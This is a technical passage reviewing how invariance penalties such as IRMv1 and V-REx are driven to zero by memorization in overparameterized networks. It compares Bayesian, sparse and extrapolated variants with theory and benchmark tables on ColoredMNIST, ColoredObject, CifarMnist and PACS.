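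The IRMv1 penalty is also zero. The risk is zero when the dummy multiplier $w=1$ and cannot go lower, so its derivative with respect to $w$ is zero there. The V-REx penalty is zero because the risks are all equal.

The logistic loss never reaches zero exactly, but it comes close enough. If every training example has a margin of 10, the IRMv1 penalty in each environment is

$$\left(\frac{10}{1+e^{10}}\right)^2\approx 2\times10^{-7},$$

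or about 2 in ten million. With λ at 10,000, this adds 0.002 to a training loss of 0.00005. The invariant rule on ColoredMNIST has a loss of 0.562, so λ would have to exceed 2.7 million before the objective favoured it over the memorizing network.

Two bounds cover networks that fit their data less closely. Lin and colleagues show that if every risk is at most ε, the V-REx penalty is at most $\varepsilon^2$. For IRMv1, Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) prove in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* that if the risks add up to at most δ, the squared gradient in each environment is at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ bounds how fast the gradient changes with the multiplier. This second bound can be very loose. For a margin of 10 it gives 0.0045, about 20,000 times the true value. With a λ of 10,000 the bound becomes 45, so it does not guarantee that a moderately good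 fit keeps a heavily weighted penalty small.

### Memorizing a few images can be enough

On ColoredMNIST, a network can drive the penalty to zero by memorizing only some of the training images. Suppose it predicts from colour, which is right on 90% of images in one training environment and 80% in the other, but memorizes half of the exceptions in the second, so that it is right on 90% of the training images in both. If it gives every answer a logit of size $\ln 9\approx2.20$ (90% confidence), the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties are both exactly zero. Its training loss is 0.325, compared with 0.562 for the invariant rule, so its objective is lower at any λ. In the test environment, it would be right about 10% of the time.

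The network has to memorize 10% of the images in one environment, which is 2,500 images in the standard dataset of 50,000 but only 250 in a dataset of 5,000. This solution is therefore much easier to reach with less data.

There is also no barrier around the invariant rule, as there is around the constant output. A network that uses shape can gradually memorize the mislabelled digits, at the same rate in both environments, while raising its confidence to match its training accuracy. Both penalties then stay at zero while the training loss falls from 0.562 towards zero.

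### More features than examples

*Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives a linear version. The model predicts a number from invariant, spurious and pure-noise features. A mask selects which features the model may use, and a linear classifier then minimizes the squared error plus the IRMv1 penalty on the training data.

If the total number of features exceeds the total number of training examples, selecting all of them brings the objective to zero. Fitting $n$ examples exactly means solving $n$ linear equations, which generally have a solution when there are more coefficients than equations. The risks and the penalty are then both zero. Selecting only the invariant features cannot do better, and normally does worse because the labels contain noise. If the spurious and noise features alone outnumber the examples, a model can reach zero without using any invariant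 feature.

A network with 120 noise features can fit 100 examples perfectly, whether the examples come from two environments or ten. More environments help only if they add enough examples to prevent a perfect fit. The theorem by Arjovsky and colleagues on the number of environments avoids this problem because it concerns exact risks, not estimates from a finite sample.

These proofs leave open which of the many perfect fits training will find. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, study this for ERM with a linear classifier, where gradient descent tends towards the fit with the smallest weights. They compare a classifier that uses invariant features and memorizes the mislabelled examples with one that uses spurious features and memorizes its own exceptions. The spurious one has to memorize

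$$n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$$

more examples, where $n$ is the number of examples, γ is the share on which the spurious feature agrees with the true label, and η is the rate of label noise. This disadvantage disappears as the noise approaches 50%. Qiao and Low assume that the spurious pattern is otherwise simpler to represent, so with enough noise it gives the smaller weights.

On the original ColoredMNIST, the spurious solution has no such disadvantage, because colour is assigned from the noisy label. Shape disagrees with that label on 12,500 of the 50,000 images, and colour on only 7,500.

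### Watching a penalty without applying it

Lin and colleagues tested whether ordinary training leads to this outcome. They trained networks on ColoredMNIST with ERM alone and only measured the V-REx penalty throughout. The networks had three layers with 64 to 1,024 hidden units, and the training sets had 10,000 or 20,000 images.

Reliance on colour was measured by swapping red and green in each test image, keeping the digit the same, and counting how often the predicted class changed. The share of changed predictions is 0% for a network that ignores colour and 100% for one that uses only colour.

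At first, both the penalty and this share were low because the networks had learned nothing. Both rose quickly as the networks learned colour. The share then fell somewhat as they learned shape, and levelled off at 60 to 70%. The penalty kept falling to nearly zero as the networks memorized the training images. It vanished sooner in wider networks and with less data. When Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with the IRMv1 penalty on 5,000 and 10,000 images, that penalty also vanished, while 70 to 80% of predictions still changed with colour.

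This shows that a network can have almost no penalty and still depend on colour, but not that training with the penalty produces such a network. Lin and colleagues therefore also trained networks with the IRMv1, V-REx and InvRat penalties. InvRat compares the shared classifier with classifiers trained separately for each environment. All three penalties fell to zero. They reduced the networks' reliance on colour, but 20 to 40% of predictions still changed with colour at the end of training.

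### Accuracy by amount of data and width

The next table gives test accuracy under reversed colours for networks with 390 hidden units per layer. Lin and colleagues added the penalty at step 200 with λ = 10,000, trained for 1,500 steps and reported the final accuracy.

| Training images | 50,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 72.45 | 70.19 | 69.45 | 66.99 | 64.15 |
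| V-REx | 69.12 | 66.94 | 63.35 | 43.17 | 32.55 |
| IRMv1 | 67.45 | 63.46 | 58.67 | 35.60 | 26.19 |
| InvRat | 66.35 | 61.05 | 57.25 | 34.28 | 25.42 |
| ERM | 10.80 | 11.08 | 13.58 | 18.20 | 21.04 |

The oracle loses only 8 points when the dataset shrinks from 50,000 to 5,000 images, so the smaller dataset still contains enough information to learn shape. IRMv1 loses 41 points and ends up only 5 points above ERM. Some of this loss may come from training length, since the original IRM code stops after 501 steps and a longer run leaves more time to memorize.

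Width has a similar effect. With 10,000 images, V-REx fell from 55.2% to 32.4% as the number of hidden units grew from 64 to 1,024. Zhou and colleagues varied the width with larger datasets:

| Hidden units per layer | 64 | 160 | 256 | 390 | 512 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, 50,000 images | 72.6 | 72.9 | 73.0 | 73.0 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| V-REx, 50,000 images | 58.4 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 68.8 | 62.4 | 59.1 |
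| IRMv1, 50,000 images | 59.8 | 68.5 | 66.1 | 63.2 | 61.9 | 60.2 |
| V-REx, 20,000 images | 51.9 | 62.5 | 62.6 | 56.1 | 52.1 | 47.4 |
| IRMv1, 20,000 images | 55.6 | 62.4 | 53.6 | 47.3 | 45.7 | 36.8 |

The smallest network also does badly, so an intermediate width works best. The number of weights does not predict where the decline begins. A network with 160 hidden units has about 88,000 weights, more than the number of images in either dataset, yet it is the best or nearly the best for both penalties. The condition from the linear result therefore does not work as a rule of thumb for networks.

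The exact scores also vary between similar experiments. With 390 hidden units and 20,000 images, IRMv1 scored 58.7% in Lin and colleagues' experiments and 47.3% in Zhou and colleagues', even though both used the same λ and nearly the same training length.

Ordinary regularization did not solve the problem. Lin and colleagues tried stronger weight decay and early stopping for IRMv1 with 10,000 images:

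| Weight decay | Early stopping | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 95.2 | 21.8 |
| 0.001 | No | 86.4 | 35.6 |
| 0.001 | Yes | 84.2 | 41.9 |
| 0.01 | No | 65.3 | 49.8 |
| 0.01 | Yes | 63.6 | 50.7 |
| 0.1 | No | 50.5 | 50.4 |

Test accuracy rises with weight decay, but only to about chance. The network memorizes the training data when weight decay is low. At a weight decay of 0.1, training accuracy is also at chance, so the network has learned almost nothing. No setting comes near the oracle's 67.0%.

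### When interpolation rules out invariance

Under Lin and colleagues' proof, a network that fits all its training data could still be invariant, if only by luck. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) describes a setting where this practically cannot happen. Interpolation means fitting the training data perfectly, and "benign overfitting" is the common finding that interpolating networks still do well on new data from the same distribution.

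Their setting has two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and inputs with $d$ dimensions:

$$\mathbf{x}\mid y\ \sim\ \mathcal{N}\big(y\,\mu_c+y\,\theta\,\mu_s,\ \sigma^2 I\big).$$

The vector $\mu_c$ is the invariant signal, and $\mu_s$ is the spurious signal, which is orthogonal to it. The number θ sets the strength and sign of the spurious signal in an environment. One training environment has θ = 1 and the other has a different value. The learner has $N_1$ and $N_2$ examples from these environments, far fewer than the number of dimensions. Wald and colleagues judge a linear classifier by its robust error, its highest error over all θ from −1 to 1.

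The theorem holds for any sample sizes above 65 per environment, provided that θ in the second environment is not too negative. There are then signal strengths, a noise level and a number of dimensions for which each of these statements holds with a probability of at least 99%:

- A two-stage algorithm finds a classifier whose robust error is below any target chosen in advance.
- A simple average of the training examples, each multiplied by its label, separates the two classes in the training data.
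- Any classifier that separates the training data with a minimum margin has a robust error of at least 50%, whatever algorithm produced it.

The last statement assumes that the two signals point in random directions, so no algorithm can have the answer built in. The required margin can be arbitrarily small, but a smaller margin requires the invariant signal to be weaker relative to the spurious one.

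Interpolation is harmful here because the dimension is high. The training examples are nearly orthogonal, so a classifier can get an example right with some margin only by including that example in its weights. Each example from the first environment adds both $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ to the weights. Examples from the second environment could cancel the spurious part if their θ were strongly negative, so the theorem restricts that value. Under this restriction, the spurious part builds up until it is at least as large as the invariant part, and some θ between −1 and 0 then cancels the invariant signal completely.

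A classifier pointing along $\mu_c$ would also separate the training data when the target error is small enough, but the training data do not contain enough information to distinguish it from the other separating classifiers. A better penalty cannot help in this setting if the classifier still interpolates.

IRMv1 tends to interpolate. Wald and colleagues prove that, for a linear model on separable data, its solution approaches the classifier with the largest margin as weight decay goes to zero. In simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other, IRMv1 and V-REx had a clearly lower robust error than ERM when there were few dimensions. Beyond about 100 dimensions, both methods began to interpolate and their advantage shrank, with IRMv1 eventually becoming almost identical to ERM.

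The two-stage algorithm applies the invariance constraint only where memorization is impossible:

1. Split the data from each environment into two halves.
2. On the first half, fit a separate linear classifier for each environment, $w_1$ and $w_2$. These may interpolate.
3. On the second half, choose two numbers $v_1$ and $v_2$ and use $v_1w_1+v_2w_2$ as the final classifier. Choose them to agree with the labels as well as possible, under the constraint that the average output for positive examples is the same in both environments.

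Suppose θ is 1 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. Apart from noise, $w_1$ is $\mu_c+\mu_s$ and $w_2$ is $\mu_c+0.5\mu_s$. Combining them with weights $v_1=-0.5$ and $v_2=1$ gives $0.5\mu_c$, which has no spurious signal. The second stage adjusts only these two weights, so it cannot memorize its examples. The held-out half shows how the two classifiers behave on new data.

Wald and colleagues also tried the idea on Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds, usually shown on matching backgrounds. They trained a linear classifier on random features computed from a pretrained network, with a penalty on the difference in false negative rates between the two backgrounds. The penalty reduced this difference only until the classifier began to interpolate, at about 1,000 features. In the two-stage version, it reduced the difference by an average of 20% at every size. Both stages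 used the full training set, so the experiment did not measure the benefit of held-out data.

The theorem covers only linear classifiers. Wald and colleagues expect it to extend to nonlinear ones but have not proved this. For a deep network, the closest equivalent is to freeze the featurizer and train a small penalized classifier on examples that were not used to train the featurizer. If the classifier reuses the featurizer's training examples, their features may already encode memorized labels.

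### Networks that do not fit their labels exactly

Memorization lowers the training loss unusually far on ColoredMNIST because a quarter of its labels are wrong. The problem also occurs on the many natural datasets with much cleaner labels, because the proof requires only a perfect fit, and a network can fit clean labels perfectly without memorizing errors. The penalty is then zero whether the network relied on the animal in the image or on the background.

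This may help explain why IRMv1 and ERM often score alike on natural images. Yoshida and Slavakis trained ResNet-18, which has over ten million parameters, with both methods. On PACS, ERM scored 76.7% and IRMv1 scored 75.5%. On VLCS, ERM scored 57.7% and IRMv1 scored 58.4%. But it is impossible to tell from these scores alone whether the penalty had vanished or had little to correct.

Results with the same network also show that size alone does not make a penalty useless. On ColoredMNIST with ResNet-18, IRMv1 reached 64.7% test accuracy, compared with 30.9% for ERM. Its training penalty was close to zero during the last 50 epochs. Two modified penalties had higher values in training and gave better test accuracy, at 66.8% and 68.1%. Overfitting lowered IRMv1's accuracy by a few points here, compared with 40 points on the smallest dataset.

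Qiao and Low found a similar gap between synthetic and natural data. In their synthetic experiments, IRM and V-REx resisted label noise better than ERM and relied less on spurious features. On real benchmarks, the penalties had no clear advantage, even with added label noise. Qiao and Low suggest that spurious correlations may harm ERM less in practice than in constructed datasets. Their synthetic result is consistent with Lin and colleagues' result if the penalties delay memorization without preventing it.

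A network that makes only one pass over its data is less likely to drive the penalty to zero without becoming invariant, because each batch is new and the penalty therefore measures behaviour on unseen examples. This risk grows with each further pass.

### Signs of penalty overfitting

The problem can be detected by computing the penalty on held-out images from the training environments, but not from the penalty on the training images. The following values are calculated for idealized rules on the original ColoredMNIST, assuming that the network is as confident on held-out images as on training images.

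| Outcome | Training loss | Training accuracy | IRMv1 penalty, training | IRMv1 penalty, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant rule | 0.562 | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Colour, with half the exceptions in one environment memorized | 0.325 | 90% | 0 | 0.024 |
| Colour, with everything memorized at a margin of 10 | 0.00005 | 100% | 0.0000002 | 2.5 |

A training penalty that vanishes while the held-out penalty stays high is therefore a strong warning that the network is not invariant, but overconfidence can cause the same pattern. A network that used only shape and gave every answer a logit of 10 would have a held-out IRMv1 penalty of 6.2, higher than the colour rule's. Multiplying all the outputs by the single number that minimizes the average held-out loss and computing the penalty again separates the two cases. The penalty then falls to zero for the shape rule and stays at 0.0075 for the colour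 rule. The held-out V-REx penalty needs no correction here because the shape rule's risks are equal across environments at any level of confidence.

Training accuracy gives another sign when the rate of label noise is known. On the original ColoredMNIST, label noise limits predictions from shape alone to 75% accuracy. IRMv1 reached 86.4% on 10,000 training images, so the network used colour, memorized images, or did both.

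Zhou and colleagues observed the same thing on a ten-class version with 20% label noise, where the ceiling is 80%. As the width grew from 64 to 640 hidden units, IRMv1's training accuracy rose from 77.0% to 89.8%. Test accuracy peaked at 65.0% with 256 units, the first width at which training accuracy passed the ceiling, and then fell to 57.5%. Predicting from colour alone gives the right label for about 85% of the training images, so the widest network must have memorized some of them. Its training accuracy also exceeded the 86.9% of an ERM network of the same width, as one would expect if memorizing exceptions is an easy way to lower the penalty.

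On natural data, the noise rate is usually unknown, but a large gap between training accuracy and held-out accuracy in the same environments still indicates memorization. High held-out accuracy in those environments isn't evidence of invariance, because the spurious feature is predictive there too. When there are signs of memorization, the simplest responses are a narrower network, more data or fewer passes over the data. Bayesian, sparse and extrapolated penalties are designed to make the larger network usable.

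## Penalties built to resist overfitting: Bayesian, sparse and extrapolated versions

An ordinary invariance penalty depends on how a single classifier performs on a fixed set of training examples, so a network that memorizes those examples can reduce the penalty to zero. Bayesian IRM replaces the single classifier with a range of classifiers. Sparse IRM keeps the penalty but limits how many weights the network can use. Yoshida and Slavakis's method computes the penalty for imagined environments that differ more than the real ones.

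### Bayesian IRM

Lin and colleagues argue that a single classifier fitted to limited data is unreliable. They replace it with a posterior, a probability distribution over classifiers that gives more weight to those that fit the data well. Each featurizer Φ has one posterior $q$ for the pooled data and another, $q_e$, for each environment $e$. If the representation contains only invariant features, the posteriors should be nearly the same. If it contains colour, the posterior for the environment where colour is more reliable will favour classifiers that rely more on colour.

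The method trains the featurizer to minimize

$$\sum_e\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\big[R^e(w\circ\Phi)\big]+\lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\big[R^e(w\circ\Phi)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q_e}\big[R^e(w\circ\Phi)\big]\Big)\Big\}.$$

Here $R^e$ is the negative log-likelihood of the data from environment $e$, which for two classes is the logistic loss. The first term is the training loss, averaged over classifiers drawn from the pooled posterior. The term in round brackets is the penalty, which measures how much better the environment's own classifiers do on its data than the shared ones do.

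Exact posteriors are too expensive to compute, so Lin and colleagues approximate each one with a Gaussian whose coordinates are independent. Training repeats five steps:

1. Take a batch from every environment and compute its representation.
2. Update the pooled posterior $q$. Its mean and variance should make the expected log-likelihood high while keeping $q$ close to a prior centred on zero.
3. Obtain each environment's posterior from the pooled one by moving the mean $\mu$ one gradient step, $\mu_e=\mu-\nabla_\mu\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}[R^e(w\circ\Phi)]$, and leaving the variance unchanged.
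4. Draw classifiers from both posteriors and estimate the penalty.
5. Update the featurizer.

Step 3 avoids fitting a new posterior for every environment at every update. It takes one gradient step instead, which is a reasonable approximation when the posteriors are already close, as the penalty encourages them to be. On ColoredMNIST with 20,000 images, this shortcut lowered test accuracy by only 0.3 points.

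Step 4 uses the same random noise for both posteriors. A sampled classifier is the mean plus random noise scaled by the posterior's spread. With separate noise, the two expected losses differ by chance even when the posteriors are identical, and this difference can be larger than the penalty once the network is almost invariant. With shared noise, most of the randomness cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. Using separate noise reduced accuracy from 67.0% to 63.9%. A version with single classifiers instead of distributions reached 57.3%, so most of the gain came from the distributions.

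Lin and colleagues prove that the penalty approaches zero for an invariant featurizer as the amount of data grows. The proof assumes that the representation and the label have the same joint distribution in every environment, which is stronger than assuming only that the relation between them is the same. The evidence that the penalty stays large when a network memorizes comes from experiments, not from the proof.

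### Why averaging over classifiers makes memorization costly

When a network memorizes its training data, its own classifier has almost no loss on any training example, but the slightly different classifiers that a posterior also includes may do worse. The Bayesian penalty falls to zero only if there is no room for improvement on average across all the classifiers in the posterior.

The efficient version of the method, which Lin and colleagues describe in their appendix, is simple enough to analyse. As in IRMv1, the classifier is a single multiplier of the output. Its mean stays at 1 and the user sets its variance by hand. For a small gradient step, the penalty is then proportional to

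$$\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu,\,\sigma^2)}\big[R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big]\Big|_{\mu=1}\right)^2 .$$

This is the IRMv1 penalty for a loss averaged over random rescalings of the output.

Suppose a network has memorized every training example with a margin of 10. Its IRMv1 penalty is about 0.0000002. If the multiplier has a standard deviation of 0.5, about 2% of draws are negative, which reverses every answer and makes the loss very high. The averaged gradient is −0.30 and its square is 0.09, so a penalty weight λ of 10,000 adds about 900 to the objective. Raising the margin further increases the penalty because the noise grows with the output. The invariant rule still has zero penalty, but at a logit of about 1.18 instead of 1.10.

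This protection depends on the variance of the draws, which is therefore another setting to tune. With a standard deviation of 0.1, negative draws practically never occur, and the squared gradient of the memorizing network is only about 0.0000006.

By the same calculation, averaging makes the penalty large for a nearly perfect fit but does not rule out every way of memorizing. For example, a network that predicts from colour and memorizes half of the exceptions in one environment has an averaged gradient of zero at a logit of about 3, so this version of the penalty does not exclude it.

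### Results for Bayesian IRM

The networks in Lin and colleagues' experiments avoided memorizing. With 10,000 ColoredMNIST images, Bayesian IRM reached 66.7% accuracy in training and 66.4% under reversed colours. The best IRMv1 run with weight decay and early stopping reached only 50.7%. As the Bayesian penalty fell towards zero, so did the share of predictions that changed with colour, which did not happen with the ordinary penalties.

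The advantage is largest when data are scarce. The next table compares Bayesian IRM with V-REx, which was the best ordinary penalty at every size in these experiments.

| Training images | Bayesian IRM, test accuracy (%) | Gain over V-REx (points) | Gap to the oracle (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 69.97 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 30,000 | 69.06 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 20,000 | 67.02 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| 15,000 | 66.78 | 10.3 | 1.3 |
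| 10,000 | 66.40 | 23.2 | 0.6 |
| 5,000 | 60.01 | 27.5 | 4.1 |

Width mattered much less than it did for V-REx. With 10,000 images, accuracy fell from 67.4% to 63.5% as the number of hidden units per layer grew from 64 to 1,024.

Using a distribution of classifiers is not enough by itself. DILU, an earlier Bayesian method, matches the outputs for examples that have the same label in different environments. When a quarter of the labels are wrong, this forces the network to treat different digits alike, and DILU scored only 43 to 52%.

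Lin and colleagues also tested a linear regression similar to the one in the original IRM paper. With 5,000 examples, the test error was 1.82 for Bayesian IRM and 2.15 for IRMv1, compared with 0.97 for the oracle. With 500 examples, it was 3.86 for Bayesian IRM and 13.75 for IRMv1. The model had only four input variables, so it could not have memorized 500 noisy examples. Bayesian IRM probably helped here by estimating the penalty more reliably, which suggests that it can help with small datasets even when memorization is impossible.

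Two tests used ResNet-18. ColoredObject shows photographed objects on coloured backgrounds, and CifarMnist joins a small photograph to a handwritten digit that serves as the spurious feature. Bayesian IRM scored 78.1% on ColoredObject, compared with 73.5% for InvRat, the best baseline. On CifarMnist, Bayesian IRM scored 59.3% and InvRat 52.3%. The oracle reached 83.7% on CifarMnist, so most of the gap between InvRat and the oracle remained.

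The extra computation is modest because only the classifier has a posterior. Training took 1.5 times as long as IRMv1 with the small network on ColoredMNIST and 1.1 times as long with ResNet-18. The finished network predicts without sampling, so it is no slower to use. Lin and colleagues found that results changed little for any λ above 1,000.

### Sparse IRM

Zhou and colleagues limit the network instead of changing the penalty. Their method, Sparse IRM, gives each weight of the featurizer a mask value $m_i$ of 0 or 1 and minimizes the usual objective $L$, which can contain IRMv1 or V-REx:

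$$\min_{v,\,\Phi,\,m}\ L(v,\ m\odot\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad m_i\in\{0,1\},\ \ \sum_i m_i\le K.$$

Here $v$ is the classifier, $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its mask value, and $K$ is the maximum number of active weights. The reasoning is that spurious and random features usually far outnumber invariant ones, so a network with too few active weights to combine many spurious and random features has to use the invariant ones to achieve a low loss.

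Gradient descent cannot adjust a mask made of zeros and ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore give each weight a probability $s_i$ of being active and minimize the expected objective, with the sum of the probabilities limited to $K$. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a random mask from the probabilities. A smooth approximation called Gumbel-Softmax gives values between 0 and 1, so gradients can pass through the draw.
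2. Compute the training loss and the penalty for the masked network.
3. Take a gradient step on the probabilities, then project them onto the allowed set. The projection finds the nearest values between 0 and 1 whose sum is at most $K$.
4. Take a gradient step on the weights.

At the end of training, one draw from the probabilities gives the final sparse network. The constraint applies from the start, so the network never has all its weights available to memorize the training data.

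### What the sparsity theorem covers

The theorem for Sparse IRM concerns the linear model in which a mask selects input features. Suppose that $K$ equals the true number of invariant features and that each of the two environments supplies $n$ examples. If

$$n>Q_1+Q_2\ln(d/\delta),$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the mask that selects exactly the invariant features has a lower objective than any other mask of at most that size. Here $d$ is the total number of features, and $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are constants that do not depend on it. Because $d$ appears inside a logarithm, going from a thousand features to a million adds only about $6.9\,Q_2$ to the required number of examples. The theorem also assumes that every spurious feature varies enough between the environments and that every invariant feature explains enough of the label.

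Du and Banerjee (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*, report that the proof contains errors because it mixes quantities computed from a finite sample with quantities for the whole distribution. The main idea still holds, since in their corrected analysis of a related penalty, the required number of examples grows polynomially with the number of invariant features and logarithmically with the total number of features. But the guarantee concerns the best of all possible subsets, and there are 17 trillion ways to choose 10 features from 100.

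Du and Banerjee also point out that Sparse IRM removes weights inside the featurizer and leaves the last layer dense, so it does not select features as the theorem describes. Their own methods apply the sparsity constraint to the last layer, using fast gradient-based procedures instead of a search over subsets. The methods can therefore be used on a pretrained network without retraining it.

Zhou and colleagues also departed from the theorem in their experiments by keeping half of all the weights, because the number of invariant features is unknown in a real network. Their ColoredMNIST network with 640 hidden units per layer has about 661,000 weights, so around 330,000 remain active. That is far more than the 50,000 training images, and more than the 305,000 weights of an ordinary network with 390 hidden units. Yet the sparse network reached 73.6% test accuracy with IRMv1, compared with 63.2%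 for the smaller ordinary network. The number of active weights alone therefore cannot explain the gain. The random masks may contribute, since the network uses a different subset of weights at every step, which makes it harder to memorize individual images.

### Sparse training compared with pruning afterwards

An earlier method, MRM, first trains the full network and then looks for a good smaller network inside it. Zhou and colleagues argue that this search comes too late. If the full network has come to rely on spurious features, the weights that carry the invariant feature may be small, and pruning by weight size will permanently delete them. The table gives test accuracy under shift for all three approaches with the IRMv1 penalty. The first four rows use networks with 640 hidden units per layer, and the last two use ResNet-18.

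| Dataset | Full network (%) | Pruned afterwards, MRM (%) | Sparse throughout (%) | Oracle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST, 50,000 images | 60.2 | 69.3 | 73.6 | 74.5 |
| ColoredMNIST, 20,000 images | 36.8 | 53.6 | 68.5 | 71.6 |
| Ten-class version, 50,000 images | 57.5 | 55.9 | 69.5 | 75.7 |
| Ten-class version, 20,000 images | 41.2 | 43.4 | 63.3 | 71.3 |
| ColoredObject | 72.5 | 58.4 | 87.4 | 87.9 |
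| CifarMnist | 51.3 | 56.7 | 63.9 | 83.7 |

Pruning afterwards sometimes helps, but on ColoredObject it is much worse than not pruning. Sparse training does best in every row. On ColoredMNIST, its accuracy rises steadily with width, from 63.5% with 64 hidden units to 73.6% with 640, while the ordinary network's accuracy falls beyond 160 units.

Sparsity without a penalty had almost no effect. A sparse ERM network of the same width scored 23.5% on ColoredMNIST, compared with 22.6% for ordinary ERM. The sparsity constraint makes the penalty more effective but does not by itself lead the network to rely on shape over colour.

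Zhou and colleagues also tested how much colour information remained in the representation by training a small network to predict an image's colour from it, using new data in which colour was unrelated to the label. The network's test accuracy was 89.2% for the ordinary IRMv1 representation, so the IRMv1 classifier could still use colour. Accuracy was 83.4% for MRM and 50.0% for Sparse IRM. The Sparse IRM result is the same as guessing, which indicates that sparse training had removed colour from the representation.

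The comparison with Bayesian IRM is less certain. On ColoredObject, Zhou and colleagues report 78.1% for Bayesian IRM and 87.4% for Sparse IRM. But the Bayesian figure is identical to the one in Lin and colleagues' paper, which used a dataset with 10% wrong labels, while Zhou and colleagues describe one with 5%. If they copied the earlier figure, Sparse IRM was tested on an easier dataset, which explains part of the nine-point difference. That part is probably small, because the oracle's scores in the two papers differ by 2.6 points.

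Removing individual weights does not speed up training on standard software, which still multiplies by the zeroed weights. Sparse IRM therefore improves accuracy but does not reduce training time.

### Extrapolating the IRMv1 penalty

Yoshida and Slavakis address the problem that training environments are often too similar, so a network can have a low loss and a small penalty in all of them while still relying on a spurious feature. They use an idea from the V-REx paper and combine real environments into a pseudo-environment that lies outside their range. The weights add up to 1 but can be negative. For example, with ColoredMNIST's colour flip rates of 10% and 20%, weights of −1 and 2 give a pseudo-environment with a rate of 30%.

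This works for any quantity that is an average over examples. The IRMv1 penalty is not one, because it averages the gradients first and then squares the result. Yoshida and Slavakis therefore square each example's gradient before averaging:

$$J_e=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,\ell\big(w\cdot\Phi(x),\,y\big)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right].$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $P_e$ is the distribution in environment $e$. This quantity is never smaller than the IRMv1 penalty. They propose two ways to use it. The first, mm-IRMv1, takes the pseudo-environment with the largest penalty, given that no weight may fall below a chosen value $\alpha_{\min}$. With $m$ environments, the result is

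$$(1-m\,\alpha_{\min})\max_e J_e+\alpha_{\min}\sum_e J_e .$$

With two environments and $\alpha_{\min}=-1$, this is twice the larger value minus the smaller one. The other version, v-IRMv1, is the sum of the $J_e$ values plus γ times their variance.

The effect on the idealized ColoredMNIST rules is mixed. The values below are calculated with $\alpha_{\min}=-1$ and the IRMv1 penalty averaged over the two environments.

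| Rule | IRMv1 penalty | mm-IRMv1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Constant output 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Invariant rule | 0 | 0.23 |
| Colour alone, logit 1.73 | 0.0075 | 0.70 |
| Everything memorized at a margin of 10 | 0.0000002 | 0.0000002 |

The new penalty separates shape from colour much more strongly than IRMv1 does. But it is no longer zero at the invariant rule, because wrong labels produce large gradients on individual examples even when the average gradient is zero. It is still practically zero for a network that has memorized all the data. With the λ of 1,000,000 that Yoshida and Slavakis used on ColoredMNIST, a network that fully minimized this objective would therefore memorize the data or output a constant.

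Their networks evidently did neither, since they reached 67 to 68% test accuracy. Training may have stopped before reaching such a solution, or the code may compute the gradients differently from the formula. In either case, the formula does not explain why the method would resist memorization.

The clearest gains come from a linear regression with ten coefficients, where memorization is not an issue. With two fairly similar environments, mm-IRMv1 reduced the error in the invariant coefficients from 0.80 to 0.22 and the error in the spurious ones from 0.46 to 0.21. Extrapolation can only increase a difference that already exists between environments, and when the environments were even more similar, the error in the invariant coefficients fell only from 1.42 to 1.01.

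With ResNet-18, the gains were smaller:

| Test accuracy (%) | ColoredMNIST | Coloured clothing images | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9 | 28.4 | 76.7 | 57.7 |
| IRMv1 | 64.7 | 74.3 | 75.5 | 58.4 |
| v-IRMv1 | 68.1 | 74.8 | 75.9 | 58.4 |
| mm-IRMv1 | 66.8 | 73.5 | 72.7 | 59.0 |
| Bayesian IRM | 66.5 | 75.5 | 76.3 | 56.7 |
| Bayesian IRM with the v penalty | 69.0 | 75.9 | 76.5 | 56.6 |

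The v version improved both IRMv1 and Bayesian IRM on ColoredMNIST, so it can complement the Bayesian approach. The mm version was less stable with the large network. Yoshida and Slavakis attribute this to the maximum in its formula, because the environment with the largest penalty can change from one step to the next, which abruptly changes the gradient. With a small three-layer network, mm-IRMv1 did better than v-IRMv1 (67.0% compared with 65.9%).

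The ColoredMNIST gains may be somewhat overstated. Yoshida and Slavakis searched over ten values of $\alpha_{\min}$ or γ and chose among runs using data from the test environment. The ordinary penalties had no comparable setting to tune, so the new ones had more chances to score well. Each result is also an average of only three runs. On PACS, the spread for v-IRMv1 was 3.8 points, far more than its 0.4-point gain.

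### How the variants compare in other researchers' tests

Zhang, Sharma and colleagues compared Bayesian IRM and Sparse IRM with other penalties on ColoredMNIST at different network widths, using small batches and ten runs for each result. Almost all the methods lost accuracy once the layers had more than 390 hidden units, the standard width. From 800 units upwards, Bayesian IRM, Sparse IRM and BLOC-IRM performed best. BLOC-IRM, the paper's own method, trains a separate classifier for each environment and averages them. The results support the claim that the Bayesian and sparse versions tolerate large networks better. The researchers reimplemented Sparse IRM because the original code was not public.

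At the standard width, there was little to gain. With small batches, both versions beat IRMv1 by less than half a point.

The gains were also small with ResNet-18, where the original papers had found large ones. The next table gives the improvement over IRMv1 in points.

| Dataset | Bayesian IRM, Lin and colleagues | Bayesian IRM, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues | Sparse IRM, Zhou and colleagues | Sparse IRM, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues |
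|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredObject | 6.7 | 0.7 | 14.9 | 0.6 |
| CifarMnist | 8.0 | 1.5 | 12.6 | 0.7 |

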